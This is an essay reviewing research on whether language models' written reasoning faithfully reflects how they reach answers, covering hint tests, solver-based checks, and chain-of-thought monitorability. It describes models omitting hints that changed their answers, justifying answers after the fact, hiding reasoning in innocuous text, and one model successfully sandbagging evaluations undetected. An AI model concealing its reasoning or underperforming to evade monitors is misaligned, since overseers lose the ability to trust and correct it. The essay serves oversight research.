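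Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, including several from late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. One hint stated that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Three others presented it as part of the question's data, as what the automatic grader expected, and as the product of unauthorised access to the answer key. The sixth only reordered the options, and Young left it out of the faithfulness scores because it added no text for a model to acknowledge. A hint counted as working only if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times with the five scored hints.

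| Model | Admits the hint, by a single judge | Admits the hint, by keywords and a panel |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 90% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 95% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81% | 72% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 95% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68% | 99% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 63% | 75% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 61% | 67% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 57% | 80% |
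| QwQ-32B | 56% | 67% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 40% | 37% |

The two columns come from the same chains of thought. For the first, Claude Sonnet 4 read each chain and decided whether the answer depended on the hint. For the second, a program searched for words such as "professor", and three other models judged the chains where it found none. The word search counts a remark like "the professor says C, but let me check" as an admission that the hint mattered, though it isn't one. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first by one method and seventh by the other, so rankings of models by this test aren't worth much unless the judging is the same, and perhaps not even then.

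Comparisons between studies are even less reliable. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 per cent in the study by Chen and colleagues and 75 per cent in Young's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a more lenient judge and possible updates to the model.

By the single judge, models acknowledged 79 per cent of the hints about a stolen answer key but only 36 per cent of the appeals to their own earlier answer. Model size explained almost none of the variation between models. Young also found that models mentioned the hint in their reasoning about 87 per cent of the time but in their final answers only about 29 per cent of the time, and interprets this as suppression. That interpretation seems too strong, because a short reply to a multiple-choice question leaves out most things and both figures come from a keyword search.

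Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for models that give the same answer to logically opposed questions. If a model answers yes to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", and argues fluently each time, at least one of the arguments was probably built to fit the answer. The paper found that models trained to reason at length generally did better, though not perfectly.

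### What an unmentioned hint proves

Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A network's computation is spread over so many values that any short description must omit most of it. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that the hint test flagged as unfaithful passed other tests of faithfulness. The objection has some merit, but it applies better to minor influences than to a hint that changed the answer. Few loan applicants would accept an explanation as merely incomplete if it omitted the one field that would have reversed the bank's decision.

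Hint tests have another problem, which is that better models may stop falling for the hints, leaving nothing to count. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measure how much an explanation helps someone predict the model. A second model sees a question and the first model's answer, and has to guess how the first model will answer a slightly different question, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

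(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent, it removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, so the score is 0.3. Eighteen models scored between 0.11 and 0.37 on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models, even stronger ones, that had given the same answer. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that other models lack. The result also held for chains of thought.

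Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong guess. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on, explaining that it would not actively intervene when the numbers were equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve.

An explanation can predict a model's answers without describing how the model produced them. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of a sum, "I carried the one," predicts the right answer to every other sum the model gets right, but the model did not add that way.

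### Turning the steps into formulas

Unlike these tests, solvers can check some of the reasoning itself, if a language model first translates each step into logic. *VeriCoT* (Feng et al., 2026) works through a chain of reasoning one step at a time, using the solver Z3 to decide whether each formula follows from the premises. If the premises are not enough, the system looks for more and labels each one as coming from the supplied text or from common sense, so that a reader can reject it.

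In one *VeriCoT* example, a child qualifies under a tax rule in 2023 if they are under 21 and live with a parent. Suppose the child was born in 2005 and a step concludes that they are under 21. The system adds the common-sense premise that nobody's age exceeds the current year minus their birth year. Z3 then searches for a case where the birth year is 2005, the age is at most 2023 − 2005 = 18, and the age is at least 21. There is none, so the step follows. With a birth year of 2001, an age of 22 would satisfy all the conditions and the step would fail. If *VeriCoT* can't translate a step, it records an error and moves on to the next.

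Feng and colleagues found that passing this check strongly predicted a correct final answer. The check is therefore useful for judging quality, but a model could write a valid chain of reasoning after settling on its answer for different reasons.

In *NSF-CoT*, Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026) try to include the model's actual reasons in the check. Their method applies to questions that come with a set of facts. It first turns the facts and each reasoning step into simple logical statements. It then estimates which facts the model relied on when writing each step, based on how the step would have fared if the facts were changed. Finally, a solver and a language model acting as judge check the step together.

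An invented case makes the stages easier to follow. The facts are that metals conduct electricity, that steel is a metal, that a certain spoon is made of steel, and that plastic melts when heated. The model writes "the spoon conducts electricity". In logic, the first three facts and the step become

Metal(x) → Conducts(x), Steel(x) → Metal(x), Steel(spoon), and Conducts(spoon).

The solver confirms that the step follows, so the full set of facts supports it. Pramanik and colleagues call this groundedness.

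The second score, validity, covers only the facts the model relied on. Suppose removing the fact about plastic makes the model much less likely to write the step, while removing the others changes nothing. The step is then grounded but not valid, because the fact about plastic has nothing to do with conduction. The third score, utility, measures whether the step helps to reach the final answer. The method combines all three into one faithfulness score.

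In the spoon example, the model probably already knows that steel is a metal, so removing that fact may have no effect, and the solver would then find that the remaining facts don't prove the step. A language-model judge can accept such a step by supplying the missing knowledge, but this gives up the solver's guarantee. Mistranslations, like that of "unless" in the insurance policy, can also make a correct step fail or an incorrect one pass.

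Pramanik and colleagues tested the method on three collections of questions: OpenBookQA and QASC, which are about school science, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several passages of text. They report that it consistently outperformed causal mediation, which estimates how much of an influence on the answer passes through the written steps; perturbation probes, which alter the steps and check for changes in the answer; and behavioural monitoring, which judges the model by its outward behaviour. The method also identified steps that harmed the model's final decision. Any such comparison depends on the criterion for calling a step unfaithful, because the model's true reasons are not known.

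### Support, dependence and match

The literature uses "faithful" for at least three properties, each of which can hold without the others. *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (2026) reports that a small Llama model reasoned faithfully in 72 per cent of the cases where its answer was right, but that figure comes from checking whether the reasoning was correct.

Support means every step follows from the evidence. Dependence means changing the text of the steps would change the answer. Match means the steps describe what the network computed.

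| Example | Support | Dependence | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| After answering 95, a model writes that it carried the one | yes | no | no |
| A model writes "it is raining" to record that a running total is odd, and reads the phrase back later | no | yes | no |
| After answering A, a model truthfully writes that it chose A because A was right in all the earlier examples | no | no | yes |

In the invented weather example, replacing "it is raining" with "the weather is wet" would keep the meaning but make the answer wrong. Researchers have shown that models can hide reasoning in ordinary-looking text. In the last example, the position of earlier answers is no evidence for A, and the remark comes too late to affect the answer, but it accurately reports what influenced the answer.

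Hint tests measure one small part of match, which is whether the text mentions a cause known to have changed the answer. Leaving the cause out is a failure of match, but mentioning it doesn't show that the rest of the chain is accurate. The tests don't measure support or dependence.

NSF-CoT's groundedness score measures support, and its utility score comes closest to measuring dependence. Its validity score combines support with an estimate of which facts influenced each step, so it gives some information about the model's reasons, but only about which facts the model used, not what the network did with them. If Claude 3.5 Haiku had written its carry-the-one account before answering, the account could have scored well on all three, because it follows from the two numbers, the model did use both, and it leads to 95. A combined score also hides which part failed. If it were a plain average,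 a step scoring 1, 1 and 0.1 would get the same 0.7 as a step scoring 0.7 on all three.

Other tests check whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or reworded it, and found that the effect on the answer varied a lot from task to task. *FACT-E* (2026) uses similar controlled changes to distinguish real dependence between steps from apparent dependence caused by bias.

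Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measure support and dependence separately and then compare them. They first work out which earlier steps are needed to justify a later one. Then they split the model's dependence on its own text into two parts, which for the final answer, in simplified form, are

log [P(answer | question, all steps) / P(answer | question)] = log [P(answer | question, supporting steps) / P(answer | question)] + log [P(answer | question, all steps) / P(answer | question, supporting steps)].

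Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 0.1 from the question alone, 0.4 with the supporting steps and 0.8 with the whole chain. The whole chain then raises the answer's log probability by log₂(0.8/0.1) = 3 bits. Two of these bits come from steps that justify the answer. The other bit comes from text that appears to have no bearing on the answer, so a third of the answer's dependence on the chain is unfaithful.

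In Liu and colleagues' experiments, higher unfaithfulness at the answer went with greater uncertainty in the model's prediction, but was only weakly and inconsistently related to whether the answer was right. Checking answers is therefore a poor substitute for checking reasoning. Their method still treats the network as a black box, and showing that the written reasoning matches the network's computation would require tracing that computation.

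### When the model has to write it down

Much of the evidence that written reasoning misrepresents how a model reaches its answer comes from questions the model can answer without writing anything, such as those with a hint that gives away the answer. Defenders of chains of thought reply that harder tasks are different, because a network can do only a limited amount of calculation before it produces its next token. They argue that on a long problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so anyone reading the text can follow what the model is doing.

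To test whether written reasoning shows how a model reached its answer, Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave Gemini models hints that were hard to use. The models had to work through the hints in writing, where a monitor could see them. This is probably the best evidence for trusting a model's written reasoning on dangerous tasks, if those tasks are hard.

This argument has a gap, because a model may need the extra tokens without needing their content. Every token it writes gives the network another round of computation, and the network can pass internal values forward alongside the text. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, call this scaffolding and list it with justification after the fact and hidden codes as the three ways a chain can be unfaithful. No single test detects all three. Planted hints can expose justification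 after the fact, damaging the chain can expose scaffolding, and rewording it can expose a code. They recommend that developers publish a set of tests for all three, and found that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind does so.

The written reasoning is also necessary only for the calculation. A model that must work through a hard hint in writing does not have to write down why it decided to follow the hint, which is often what an overseer most wants to know.

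How hard a task must be before a model needs written reasoning changes over time. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes an experiment to estimate this limit, which blocked written reasoning in 14 models on 43 benchmarks and graded the questions by how long people need to solve them. The limit rose noticeably in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Davies and Bearman report that its system card described the set of tasks the model can do without any chain of thought as "greatly expanded".

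OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the model was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what it wrote. When testers told it to underperform on evaluations without being caught, it succeeded. But OpenAI found no sign of hidden codes and concluded that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning, as the necessity argument predicts.

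The other developers' results are less dramatic. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, though its reasoning was still legible and, after adjusting for the length of the reasoning, it had no more control over that reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's scores for unfaithful thinking have been falling in its more powerful models but have not reached zero.

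The necessity argument also assumes that models will continue to reason in text. Researchers have built experimental models that reason in internal values instead, and press reports suggested that GPT-6 Astra can pass its computation through the same layers repeatedly before writing a token, though OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Such a design would let a model do more reasoning without writing it down, so fewer tasks would require a chain of thought.
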